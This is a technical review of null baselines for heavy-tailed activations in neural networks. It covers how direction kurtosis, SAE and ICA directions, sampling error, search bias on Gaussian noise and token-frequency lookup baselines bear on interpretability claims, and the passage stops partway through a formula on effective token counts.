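# Null baselines for heavy-tailed activations in neural networks: untrained networks, token frequency and dataset artifacts

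## Excess kurtosis as a sign of an interpretable direction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how the network computes with them. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. Several interpretability methods rely on the observation that some weighted sums of these activations stay near zero on most text and become very large on a little of it. The text that produces the large values often has something obvious in common, such as a particular word, a citation or the subject of video games.

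Excess kurtosis is the usual measure of heavy tails. It is 0 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and large when a few values lie far from the rest. High kurtosis also has causes other than learned computation, and some of them may be present in an untrained network. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a null baseline, which is the value a measure takes when the claimed cause, here learned computation, is absent and everything else is as similar as possible.

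### Activations, directions and two ways of finding them

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and in Pythia-70M, a small research model, it has 512 coordinates.

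A direction is a unit vector $v$ in this space. Projecting the activation $h_i$ at position $i$ onto $v$ gives one number, $z_i = \langle v, h_i \rangle$, and over many positions these numbers form a distribution. Researchers study directions other than the 512 coordinates because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap and need not line up with any coordinate.

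The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a one-hidden-layer network that rebuilds activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top} c,$$

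where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and each row of $M$ is one dictionary direction. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens. Many later SAEs use separate matrices for the two steps, and the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction is then its decoder direction.

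Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older method that takes less compute. It centres the data and whitens them with a linear transformation that removes all correlations and gives every direction unit variance. It then looks for the rotation whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Since every direction has the same variance, this search depends only on the shape of the distribution. If activations are linear mixtures of independent sources, ICA provably recovers the sources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two reasons to doubt that they are. Classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, whereas superposition implies more, and the underlying features may not be independent. Without those assumptions, ICA can still be used to search for non-Gaussian directions, but it is no longer guaranteed to recover the sources.

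### The definition and a worked example

Direction kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of the projections onto one direction over $n$ token positions:

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i - \bar{z})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i - \bar{z})^2\right)^2} - 3 .$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the mean projection. Dividing by the squared variance makes the measure independent of scale, and subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian zero.

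Suppose the projections at ten token positions are nine zeros and a 10. The mean is 1, so nine deviations are −1 and one is 9. The variance is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9, and the fourth central moment is (9 × 1 + 6,561)/10 = 657. Excess kurtosis is therefore 657/81 − 3, or about 5.1. The 10 contributes 6,561 of the 6,570 in the sum of fourth powers. For comparison, the numbers 1 to 10 have an excess kurtosis of about −1.2.

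Replacing the 10 by 1,000 would change nothing, because the variance grows in step. What matters in this example is how rarely the direction is active. For a feature that is simply on at a fraction $p$ of positions and off elsewhere,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

A feature that is either on or off has an excess kurtosis of 5.1 if it is on at one position in ten, 95 at one in a hundred and 995 at one in a thousand. The excess kurtosis falls to zero when the feature is on at about 21% of positions, and it is negative when the feature is on half the time. A clear feature, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, can therefore have low or negative excess kurtosis just because it is common.

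People often describe excess kurtosis as "tail weight", but *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) warns against taking this literally. A distribution can have light tails and arbitrarily large kurtosis, like the on-off feature, which never exceeds a fixed bound. It can also have heavy tails and negative kurtosis. A distribution with zero excess kurtosis need not be Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals −1 or 1 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has zero excess kurtosis. "Heavy-tailed" is shorthand in this literature for "large $\kappa$", but anyone who draws a conclusion about extreme values should look at the histogram.

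### Why a rare feature should stand out from interference

In superposition, a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular. The case for kurtosis depends on this interference being close to Gaussian. Cunningham and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent contributions approaches a Gaussian. A year earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had also observed that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian individually, but that a superposition of them looks more Gaussian as their number grows.

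A short calculation shows how fast this happens. If a projection is a sum of independent parts, and part $j$ has excess kurtosis $\kappa_j$ and supplies a share $s_j$ of the total variance, then

$$\kappa = \sum_j s_j^2 \, \kappa_j .$$

A feature that is on at 1% of positions has an excess kurtosis of 95. The sum of a thousand such features, independent and with equal variance, has an excess kurtosis of 95/1,000, or about 0.1. If one feature supplies half the variance along a direction and Gaussian interference supplies the rest, the excess kurtosis is 0.25 × 95, or about 24. If the feature supplies only a tenth of the variance, the excess kurtosis is less than 1. A direction therefore has to align fairly well with a rare feature for kurtosis to reveal the feature, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space almost never aligns that well.

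The argument assumes that features are independent, and in text many are not. Words about courts often appear together, as do the symbols of a programming language. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes interference as unstructured noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated; correlated features can instead reinforce one another. Activations along a random direction may then reflect a whole cluster of correlated features and be less Gaussian than the theorem suggests.

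Activations in real networks can be heavy-tailed even along random directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on ESM3, a model of protein sequences. Excess kurtosis along a random direction was near 0 in layer 8 and 1.11 in layer 29. Across 5,000 random directions in layer 29, the median of the largest projection was 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data. An analyst therefore has to measure the kurtosis of random directions in the layer under study rather than assume it is zero.

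### The evidence that kurtosis tracks meaning

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether kurtosis is related to interpretability by correlating it with an auto-interpretability score. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a latent and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 used that explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

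Their paper gives the correlation between this score and kurtosis as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the accompanying table. The figures for skewness, a measure of asymmetry, are 0.19 and 0.20, so which statistic correlates more strongly with the score depends on which version is right. Either way, the correlation with kurtosis is weak, corresponding to about 6% or 2% of the variance in scores. The correlation with variance was weaker still, at 0.02.

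Two features of the design make these numbers hard to generalize to other directions. First, the kurtosis was measured on the latents' activations, after ReLU had cut off everything below a threshold, rather than on plain projections. Second, half the fragments used for scoring come from the top of the distribution. When a latent has a few very large values, those fragments contrast easily with the random ones, so some of the correlation may come from the scoring procedure. Cunningham and colleagues recognized this risk in their main comparison and repeated it with only random fragments, and the SAE still beat the alternatives. However, the published correlations with kurtosis use the mixed scores.

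*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a larger comparison on three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each model, Liu and Han collected residual stream activations at one million token positions from a sample of the Pile, a large public text corpus, and scaled each activation to unit length. In each layer, they used the same activations to compute direction kurtosis for three families of directions: 32,768 random unit vectors, the decoder directions of publicly released SAEs, and the directions found by ICA. The median random direction stayed close to Gaussian, SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. This order held in all three models.

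ICA's top position confirms that the algorithm worked, since ICA selects for non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative because those SAEs were not trained to maximise kurtosis, but it is not fully independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Qing Qu and others that finding a sparse, overcomplete dictionary can be posed as finding the directions with the largest fourth-power norm. On centred data with equal variance in every direction, these are also the directions with the largest kurtosis. A sparsity penalty may therefore favour heavy-tailed directions whether or not they are interpretable.

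To test whether the directions are interpretable, Liu and Han had annotators label 50 randomly chosen ICA components from each model. Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label and 8 remained unclear. Six of the eight unclear components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and the other two have 11 and 75. The lowest value among the high-confidence components is also 1.2, for a Gemma component that responds to phrases giving the time of an event. In this sample, low kurtosis is therefore a fair warning sign, but among components with higher kurtosis, the value is a poor predictor of label quality.

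Even that reading needs some caution, because the annotators could see each component's kurtosis in the annotation tool. The audit also covered only ICA components, so it does not measure how often people find patterns in random directions.

Liu and Han also tested the components on sparse probing, in which a simple classifier has to recognise a concept from a few features. ICA did about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance. This supports the narrower claim that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to interpretable directions than variance. In an earlier comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, ICA had scored below SAEs in most layers. Liu and Han attribute that result partly to an ICA implementation that works poorly on language-model activations.

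### Kurtosis over positions, coordinates and vocabulary

The phrase "kurtosis of activations" refers to different quantities in several papers. Direction kurtosis is computed along one direction over many token positions, while coordinate kurtosis is computed over all coordinates at a single token position.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each activation vector to test whether individual coordinates of the residual stream have any special status. In theory they should not, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match and obtain the same function. If the network represents each feature by a random direction, the coordinates of any activation vector behave like draws from a Gaussian, and their kurtosis should be 3 (an excess kurtosis of 0). In a model with 200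 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, they found values far above 3. After they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the average fell to almost exactly 3.

The kurtosis along a direction $v$ stays the same when $v$ and every activation $h_i$ are rotated by the same rotation $R$, because the projections do not change: $\langle Rv, Rh_i \rangle = \langle v, h_i \rangle$. Rotation therefore moves the heavy-tailed directions without removing any of them. This makes a random rotation a good control for a claim about coordinates, but it cannot test a claim that some heavy-tailed direction exists.

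The two quantities can also differ greatly. Suppose one of 1,280 coordinates has Gaussian fluctuations around 20 across positions, while the rest vary like standard Gaussians around zero. The kurtosis across each row is roughly 74 because one value is much larger than the others, but the excess kurtosis down that coordinate's column is 0. Cunningham and colleagues found that coordinate directions were no more interpretable than random ones in the Pythia models they studied.

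Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, but the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. Training can evidently produce kurtosis that the network does not need, so the special status of the coordinates looks like a side effect. The tentative explanation is the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately.

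*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measures a third quantity, which is computed from weights. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding matrix, which converts internal vectors into one score per vocabulary token, and takes the kurtosis of those scores. High kurtosis means that the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens. The paper compares neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. The calculation uses no text and counts each vocabulary token once, however common it is.

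| Quantity | Numbers that enter the calculation | Effect of a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction kurtosis | One projection per token position | None, if the direction rotates too |
| Coordinate kurtosis | All coordinates of one activation vector | Excess kurtosis falls to about 0 |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | One score per vocabulary token for one weight vector | None, if the unembedding matrix rotates too |

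### What random directions leave untested

Liu and Han call their random directions a null baseline. Comparing a direction with them can show whether it is unusual for that network and text, but cannot show that training made it unusual, because the activations projected onto the random directions also come from the trained network.

Selected directions can have higher kurtosis than random ones even when nothing has been learned. This would happen if the network were replaced by a fixed table that assigns each token an arbitrary random vector. A random direction mixes the values of thousands of tokens and looks roughly Gaussian. A direction that points at the vector of one uncommon token is large on that token and small elsewhere, so its kurtosis is high, and an annotator would label it correctly and with confidence.

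Testing whether training creates excess kurtosis requires comparing networks with different amounts of training. Avrahamy and colleagues did this for vocabulary kurtosis by tracking OLMo-2-1124-7B through pre-training. The median over neurons was near zero at initialisation and rose sharply early on, which is good evidence that training creates high kurtosis in the weights. It does not establish whether training does the same for activations, which depend on the text as well as the weights.

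High kurtosis in a direction has at least five possible sources other than an interpretable feature. An untrained network may already contain heavy-tailed directions, since even random weights turn different tokens into different vectors. Uneven token frequencies give high kurtosis to any direction that responds to one uncommon word, which may explain much of the score of 298 for the "after" component in Liu and Han's audit. A massive activation, a single coordinate that exceeds typical values by orders of magnitude at a very few positions, can dominate the sum of fourth powers used to compute kurtosis. A rare document or a repeated string can supply nearly all of a direction's large values. This may explain the kurtosis of 184 for a Qwen component that Liu and Han's annotators labelled, with low confidence, as a memorised string in code. Finally, a search for high kurtosis will return whatever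 scores highest, including defects. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", barely trained vocabulary entries with extreme vectors, because their search kept converging on them.

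## Estimating kurtosis and the false positives of searching for it

A search for heavy-tailed directions always returns a direction, even when the data are pure noise. Running the search on Gaussian data, whose true excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction, shows how much kurtosis the search itself produces. This control needs no second network. It accounts for both the random error in estimating kurtosis along a fixed direction and the much larger upward bias from choosing a direction because its estimate was high.

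### Sampling error along one direction

For $n$ independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimated excess kurtosis has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$, or 0.005 for a million token positions. To derive the 24, take values $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1. An error in the estimated fourth moment changes the kurtosis estimate by the same amount. An error in the estimated variance changes it by −6 times as much, because the formula divides by the squared variance and the Gaussian fourth moment is 3. The total error is therefore approximately the average of $z^4 - 6z^2 + 3$ over the $n$ values, and for a Gaussian this polynomial has mean 0 and variance 24.

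The formula fails for the directions that researchers care about, because it assumes that the projections are Gaussian, and in those directions they aren't. In general, the error depends on the eighth moment of the projections, so extreme values dominate it even more than they dominate the kurtosis. For some heavy-tailed distributions the eighth moment is infinite, and the error then shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

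If an on-off feature is on at a small fraction $p$ of $n$ positions, its excess kurtosis is about $1/p$. The estimate has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the number of active positions. For a feature that is on at one position in a thousand, a million positions give an estimate of 995 with a standard error of about 32, more than 6,000 times the standard error for the same number of Gaussian values. If the feature is on at only ten of the million positions, the standard error is about a third of the estimate.

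### The ceiling set by sample size

Sample size also limits how large an estimate can be. Suppose that $n-1$ projections are zero and one is not. This is the on-off feature with $p = 1/n$, so the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{n^2}{n-1} - 6 = n - 5 + \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The excess kurtosis of $n$ numbers is highest when all but one of them are equal. The maximum is 5.1 for ten numbers, as in the worked example of nine zeros and a 10, and 999,995 for a million. With $k$ equal spikes instead of one, the value falls to about $n/k$. Very high estimates from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. For example, a direction that isolates a single token position has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000 in a sample of 10,000 and about a million in a sample of a million.

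Real projections also vary between the spikes, so the size of a spike matters too. A value $x$ standard deviations from the mean contributes $x^4/n$ to the kurtosis of $n$ values. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) gives the example of 1,000 values with unit variance, one of which equals 10. That value contributes 10,000/1,000 = 10, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7 whatever the other 999 values are. With a million positions, a value must lie about 56 standard deviations from the mean to contribute as much. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* puts the largest of 100,000 Gaussian values near 4.26 standard deviations, where it contributes only about 0.003.

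Dividing $n$ by a published kurtosis gives a quick estimate of the maximum number of equally large values that could produce it. An excess kurtosis of 300 over a million positions can come from at most about 3,300 such values. If they supply only a tenth of the variance, about 33 are enough.

### Why most random projections look Gaussian

Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional point cloud are approximately normal. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) lists this result among the obstacles to searching such data for structure, which statisticians call projection pursuit. The theorem requires the data vectors to have nearly the same length and to be nearly orthogonal to one another, as *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains. The data need not be random or built from independent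 features.

The explanation treats the activations as fixed and the direction as random. Let $g$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, which points in a uniformly random direction. Each projection $\langle g, h_i \rangle$ is then Gaussian with variance $\lVert h_i \rVert^2$, and the covariance between the projections at positions $i$ and $j$ is $\langle h_i, h_j \rangle$. If the activations have equal lengths, the projections all have the same variance, and if the activations are orthogonal, the projections are independent. When both conditions hold, the $n$ projections look like $n$ draws from a single Gaussian. Meckes (2009) extends the result to projections onto several directions at once, where the number of directions can grow as the logarithm of the dimension.

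Activations can break both conditions. When their lengths differ, the projections form a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of about

$$3 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lVert h \rVert^2)}{(\mathrm{mean}\, \lVert h \rVert^2)^2}.$$

If the squared length has a standard deviation equal to 60% of its mean, the formula gives 1.08. Unequal lengths could therefore explain a value like the 1.11 in layer 29 of ESM3, although the formula alone is not evidence that they did. Row normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length, removes this source of kurtosis. Liu and Han's random directions are therefore near-Gaussian partly because of their preprocessing. The orthogonality condition fails when a few directions hold most of the variance, because nearly every random projection then reflects the distribution along those few.

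A random projection that looks Gaussian is not evidence that the data lack structure, because the theorem holds whatever the structure is. Xiao, Bai and Calhoun (2026) derive the corresponding rate for mixtures of independent sources in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures*. Excess kurtosis shrinks as $1/R$, where $R$ is the effective number of sources in the projection.

### What a search finds in pure noise

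Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, analysed how far the best projection can depart from the typical one when the data contain nothing to find. They took independent Gaussian vectors with identity covariance and let the dimension $d$ and the sample size $n$ grow together. The answer depends on the ratio $d/n$:

- If the ratio goes to infinity, some projection of the noise approximates any distribution at all.
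- If it settles at a positive number, some non-Gaussian distributions are within reach and others are not.
- If it goes to zero, every projection is asymptotically Gaussian.

Some of these results extend to centred data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Heavy-tailed activations do not meet that condition.

Most analyses of language models look safe by this standard, but the theorem concerns the overall shape of the distribution, not its kurtosis. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so a million positions give a ratio below 0.001. One point in that million can still change the kurtosis a great deal without altering the overall shape.

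To see how much, suppose we project all the noise vectors onto the direction of one of them. That vector's squared length is about $d$, so its own projection is about $\sqrt{d}$, while the other projections behave like standard Gaussians. By the $x^4/n$ rule, the excess kurtosis along this direction is about $d^2/n$. Keeping it low requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$, not just much larger than $d$.

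| Coordinates | 10,000 positions | 100,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (Pythia-70M) | 26 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 768 (GPT-2 Small) | 59 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 530 | 53 | 5.3 |

These values come from pointing the direction at a typical noise vector, without any optimisation. Pointing it at the longest of the million vectors raises the last entry from 5.3 to about 7. Directions can be chosen in the same way for real activations. In any centred dataset with $d$ linearly independent coordinates, each position has a direction along which it lies the most standard deviations from the mean, and the square of that distance, in standard deviations, averages exactly $d$ over positions.

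Random directions show almost none of this effect. Among 32,768 random directions in a million Gaussian vectors, the highest estimate of excess kurtosis would be about four standard errors above zero, or 0.02. A direction found by a search therefore needs to be compared with the results of a search on noise, because random directions are not fitted to the sample.

Knowing which non-Gaussian projections exist does not tell an analyst which ones a particular algorithm will find. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) derives outer bounds on the distributions that projections can have when $n/d$ stays fixed. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) treats the computational difficulty of finding non-Gaussian projections as a separate problem. FastICA, the usual algorithm for ICA, may miss the worst direction in the noise or land on it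 repeatedly, depending on its starting points and the function it maximises, so an analyst has to run it to find out.

Searches for unusually low kurtosis have the same weakness. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) shows that Gaussian noise contains spurious kurtosis minima that deepen as the number of searched dimensions grows, and that confining the search to the true signal subspace removes this failure. Restricting projections to a few of the original variables also helps, because in the setting of Bickel and colleagues all such projections become Gaussian in the limit. Claims about single neurons are therefore much less vulnerable to this problem than claims about arbitrary directions.

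### Spikes and bumps

Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário described in 1999, in *Spikes and bumps*, what ICA returns when it has too few samples. The textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues reproduces the experiment. Three heavy-tailed source signals with 500 time points each went into 500 mixtures, with a very small amount of Gaussian noise added to every mixture. ICA then ran on different numbers of principal components:

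- With 3 components, it recovered all three sources.
- With 50, the sources were visible but noisier.
- With 400, it returned signals that were almost zero everywhere except for one spike.

The $d^2/n$ rule gives about 0.02, 5 and 320 for these cases. The spikes at 400 dimensions are the solutions that come closest to the sample ceiling and are unrelated to the sources.

The experimenters then smoothed the mixtures with a ten-point moving average and again kept 50 components. This time ICA recovered none of the three sources and returned broad bumps instead. If a signal is roughly constant over blocks of $k$ points, its $n$ points carry about as much information as $n/k$ independent ones. Here that is about 50 independent points in 50 dimensions, few enough for ICA to produce almost any output.

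Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, found both artifacts, spikes and bumps, in artificial signals and in magnetic recordings of brain activity. They add that considerable noise can also cause spikes. They argue that bumps are a more severe problem in data whose power spectrum falls off as $1/f$, where slow fluctuations dominate, and that the strict ICA model cannot solve this problem.

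The textbook's main remedy is to reduce the dimension with principal component analysis before running ICA, but this may discard a rare feature with little variance. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) points out that principal component analysis has difficulty separating non-Gaussian components from Gaussian ones of comparable variance. When more data is available, using it is safer than reducing the dimension.

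### Why neighbouring tokens count for less

Activations at successive token positions resemble the smoothed signals more than the independent ones, because neighbouring positions share most of their context. A feature that tracks a document's subject can stay active for hundreds of tokens, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of separate runs of tokens than to the number of positions.

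Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 of a million positions. If these positions are independent, the relative standard error of its kurtosis is about 3%. If they form ten runs of 100 tokens in ten documents, the error is about 32%. Sampling positions at random within documents separates adjacent tokens, but tokens from the same document still share a topic, author and format. Liu and Han, for example, take a million positions per model from a 10,000-document subset of the Pile, or about 100 per document on average.

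Resampling whole documents gives a standard error for the kurtosis that accounts for correlation between tokens in the same document. The analyst draws as many documents as the dataset holds, with replacement, recomputes the kurtosis, and repeats the process a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, though only roughly when a handful of documents contain all the large values.

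### Building the Gaussian control

The control applies the complete analysis to noise that has the same mean, covariance and sample size as the activations.

1. Split the data by document into a search set and a held-out set. A split by token position would put parts of the same passage on both sides.
2. Apply all preprocessing, including any row normalisation, to the search set. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the result.
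3. Draw $n$ noise vectors $x = \mu + Lg$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian and $LL^{\top} = \Sigma$.
4. Run the same search on the noise, with the same number of components, objective, starting procedure and stopping rule. Keep the kurtosis of every direction it returns, and above all the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise. If the activations were Gaussian with independent positions, their highest value would exceed the highest values of 19 noise runs only one time in 20.
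6. Fix the directions found in the real search set, project the held-out activations onto them, and recompute the kurtosis.

The covariance makes no difference to a method that fully whitens its input, because whitening removes it. It matters when the analysis keeps only the leading principal components, or when the search consists of training an SAE. For an SAE, the control is a second SAE trained on the noise.

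Independent noise vectors lack the correlation between tokens, so a threshold based on them can be too low. To keep that correlation, the analyst can centre the activations, cut the documents to equal length, and form each synthetic document as a weighted sum of all the real ones, drawing new Gaussian weights each time. Given the real data, the synthetic documents are exactly Gaussian and keep the average correlations between coordinates and between positions. This works only if the variance is similar at all positions, because pooling positions with different variances creates heavy tails again. The first token often has an unusually large activation and may need to be left out.

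The held-out estimate in step 6 removes selection bias. A direction that points at one noise vector in the search set has no special relation to new noise, so in the Gemma-sized example its excess kurtosis would fall from 5.3 to within a few hundredths of zero. A direction that follows a recurring pattern in the text keeps most of its excess kurtosis, though some decline is normal because the search favours directions whose estimates happened to be too high.

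Testing on held-out data can also reject a real feature. If the feature occurs in only three documents, a random half of the dataset contains none of them about one time in eight. Duplicated documents cause the opposite error, because a direction that fits only one passage can pass the test if copies of that passage are on both sides of the split. Removing duplicates before the split prevents this.

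A direction that passes both tests is non-Gaussian in the population of documents, and its kurtosis is not a product of the search. The tests do not show whether the network learned the direction, since the fixed table of random token vectors described earlier would also pass them.

### Robust measures and rare features

Other measures of non-Gaussianity give less weight to extreme values. One is the log-cosh contrast, which is common in FastICA implementations and which Liu and Han also use. It compares the average of $\log\cosh z$ with its value for a Gaussian. For large $|z|$, $\log\cosh z$ grows in proportion to $|z|$, whereas kurtosis uses $z^4$, so a single position has less effect on the log-cosh estimate. Hyvärinen and colleagues recommend log-cosh as a general-purpose choice and consider kurtosis well justified only for components with negative excess kurtosis and no outliers. In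 their simulations with ten heavy-tailed sources, FastICA separated the sources more accurately with log-cosh than with kurtosis, even without added outliers.

Quantile measures depend only on chosen percentiles. One divides the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles by the distance between the 25th and 75th. L-kurtosis is a ratio built from averages of ordered values. To get the numerator, take random groups of four values and compute the expected value of the largest minus three times the second largest, plus three times the third largest, minus the smallest, then divide by four. The denominator is half the expected gap between two random values. Every term is linear in the data, so a spike counts in proportion to its size.

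The next table compares these measures on three distributions with unit variance: a Gaussian, a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential with moderately heavy tails), and a Gaussian plus a feature that is on at one position in 10,000 and supplies a tenth of the variance.

| Measure | Gaussian | Laplace | Gaussian plus rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Mean log-cosh | 0.375 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
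| Percentile ratio | 2.91 | 4.32 | 2.91 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.123 | 0.236 | 0.127 |

Kurtosis ranks the rare feature far above the Laplace distribution, while all the other measures rank it below. The percentile ratio does not detect the feature because it lies beyond the 97.5th percentile. More extreme percentiles would detect it, but their estimates depend on fewer positions, which brings back the sampling problem. L-kurtosis changes by only 0.004. The log-cosh average changes noticeably, mainly because the rare feature takes variance away from the rest of the distribution. If the feature supplied 1% of the variance instead of 10%, that change would be roughly a tenth as large.

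FastICA can be sensitive to outliers even when its objective is robust. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that, even with robust whitening, an extreme data point can have unlimited influence on the solution if it lies almost at right angles to the estimated direction. Ordinary whitening adds another weakness, because a few very long vectors can distort the covariance matrix it uses.

Rare features and isolated accidents produce the same kind of tail, so a measure that downweights one will also downweight the other. It therefore makes sense to search with log-cosh, which is less likely to settle on a single position, and then report held-out kurtosis and L-kurtosis for each direction. If kurtosis is high but L-kurtosis is near its Gaussian value, a few positions determine the result, and the analyst should read the text at those positions before naming the direction.

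## The kurtosis that token frequency alone produces

The fixed table of random token vectors described earlier is a token lookup baseline, a model whose activation depends only on the current token. Nothing in the table is learned, but its activations can still have directions with an excess kurtosis in the hundreds, because some tokens occur in text thousands of times more often than others.

The baseline stores one vector $e_t$ for each token $t$, so it produces one value per token along a direction $v$, $z_t = \langle v, e_t \rangle$. Over token positions, each value has weight $p_t$, the share of positions that hold token $t$. The kurtosis along $v$ therefore depends only on the vectors and the token frequencies, and an analyst can calculate it without running a network.

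### A perfect single-token detector

Suppose the projection is 1 on a single token with frequency $p$ and 0 on every other token. The mean is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the fourth central moment is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\,[1 - 3p(1-p)].$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives the on-off formula used earlier:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6.$$

Under Zipf's law with $V$ tokens, the token of rank $r$ has frequency $p_r = 1/(r H_V)$, where $H_V = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1V$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. For 50,000 tokens, close to the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary, $H_V$ is about 11.4. The most common token has a frequency of 0.088 and its detector has an excess kurtosis of 6.5, while the token of rank 1,000 has a frequency of 0.000088 and its detector has an excess kurtosis of about 11,400.

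After the first few ranks, the excess kurtosis is roughly 11.4 times the token's frequency rank. Sorting perfect single-token detectors by kurtosis therefore just sorts the tokens by rarity, up to the sample ceiling described in the previous section. Two detectors can be equally clean and easy to label while their kurtosis differs by a factor of a thousand.

### Random embeddings

A perfect detector needs a projection of exactly zero on every other token, which is impossible with 50,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions. A more realistic calculation includes the overlap between the vectors.

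Let each stored vector consist of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let $v$ be the unit vector that points along one token's own embedding. On that token, the projection equals the length of the embedding, which is about $\sqrt{d}$. On any other token, the projection is a standard Gaussian number, because the two embeddings are independent. A fraction $p$ of positions therefore has the value $\sqrt{d}$, and the rest look like standard Gaussian noise. The second moment is about $1 + pd$ and the fourth is about $3 + pd^2$, so

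$$\kappa \approx \frac{3 + pd^2}{(1 + pd)^2} - 3.$$

A very rare token produces the spike at too few positions to matter. For a very common token, the spike supplies nearly all the variance, so the token's frequency limits the kurtosis. The kurtosis peaks between these cases, where setting its derivative to zero gives $pd = 1 - 6/d$. The peak is therefore close to $p = 1/d$, where the kurtosis is about $(d+3)/4$ before subtracting 3 and the token supplies half the variance along its own direction.

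GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, which gives a peak excess kurtosis of about 190 near rank 67. For roughly 350 tokens, from rank 13 to rank 366, the direction of the token's own embedding has an excess kurtosis above 100. The peak's height depends only on the number of dimensions. It is about 126 for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and about 574 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. All of these directions would also pass the comparisons with random directions, Gaussian noise and held-out documents described earlier.

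### How accurate the approximation is

The formula ignores the mean of the projections, which matters only when the token is very common. At rank 1 it gives an excess kurtosis of about 8, while subtracting the mean gives about 6. The formula also assumes that all embeddings have the same length. The squared length of a 768-dimensional Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean, so this assumption matters little for random embedding tables, but it matters more for trained embeddings, whose lengths can vary with token frequency.

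The weakest assumption is that the other tokens form a smooth Gaussian background. There are 49,999 of them, but a few common ones fill most of the positions. A standard way to count how many tokens effectively contribute is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2},$$

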